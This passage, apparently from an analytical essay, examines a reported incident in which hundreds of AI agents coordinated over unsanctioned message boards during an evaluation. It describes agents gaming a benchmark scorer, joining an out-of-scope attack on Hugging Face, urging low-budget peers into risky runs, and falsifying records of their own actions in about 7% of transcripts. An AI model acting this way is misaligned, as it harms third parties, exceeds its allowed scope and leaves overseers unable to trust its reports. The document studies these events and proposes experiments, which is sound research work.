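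Some agents took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and urged them to run experiments that might end their runs. One recruiter argued that an agent had nothing to lose because it could no longer score, while the experiment's result could save hundreds. The recruiter was comparing consequences in plain words, which no trained policy in the earlier cases did.

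The agents' plans also changed with events. When one agent reported progress against Hugging Face, another wrote that this was more important than its current project and it should switch. Hundreds of others also switched. The main coordinator assigned agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the benchmark, which it hoped existed but thought unlikely. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

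### What the messages leave unproved

A message announcing a plan doesn't show that each agent who followed it weighed the alternatives. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% quickly joined the attack. METR reports that the agents recognised it as out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. They may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Joining in could therefore have been a learned habit.

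Shared training may also have helped the agents communicate. The first message on the main board was so short that it should have been hard to understand without more context, yet other agents repeatedly understood messages like it. METR suggests that they could do so because they were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. So even when agents can exchange messages, it is unclear how much of their coordination comes from their similarity, as in the silent matching games.

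The volume of messages does not measure how well the agents coordinated. The agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period METR examined. METR thinks they reached some milestones that no single agent could have reached alone, but finds it difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The record also has weaknesses. Three people could not read that much text, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to review it. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent falsified parts of the record of its own actions, although the cases METR found were small tests. The broad pattern is hard to doubt because it appears in thousands of messages as well as in the transcripts, but any single anecdote is less certain.

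How much autonomy the agents showed depends on which aim one considers. They chose their own means, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But the evaluation had given them the goal of passing the benchmark. Helping other agents at the expense of one's own task is harder to explain that way. It might reflect a goal that nobody assigned, but training to collaborate could also explain it.

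Experiments could settle some of this. An experimenter could restart an agent from a saved point in a harmless simulation and tell it that the scorer checks only the final answer. An agent that wanted a passing score should then submit its answer and stop. The experimenter could instead tell the agent that its own task had already passed, to see whether it kept working for the other agents. The experimenter could also change an assignment to say that somebody else had finished the job, to test whether the agent revises its plan or just carries out the next order.

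METR couldn't run such tests on the main model because it had no access to the model. OpenAI says it has deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available but accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.
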